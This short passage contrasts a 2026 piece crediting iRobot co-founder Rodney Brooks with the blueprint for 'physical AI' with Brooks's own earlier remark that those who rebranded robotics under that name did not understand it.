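Others connect Brooks's early robots with today's more readily than he does. In October 2026, Afifi-Sabet credited him in *Quote of the day by iRobot co-founder Rodney Brooks* with laying the blueprint for "physical AI", a fashionable name for AI that controls machines. Three months earlier, Brooks had written that the people who rebranded robotics as "physical AI" had no understanding of it.
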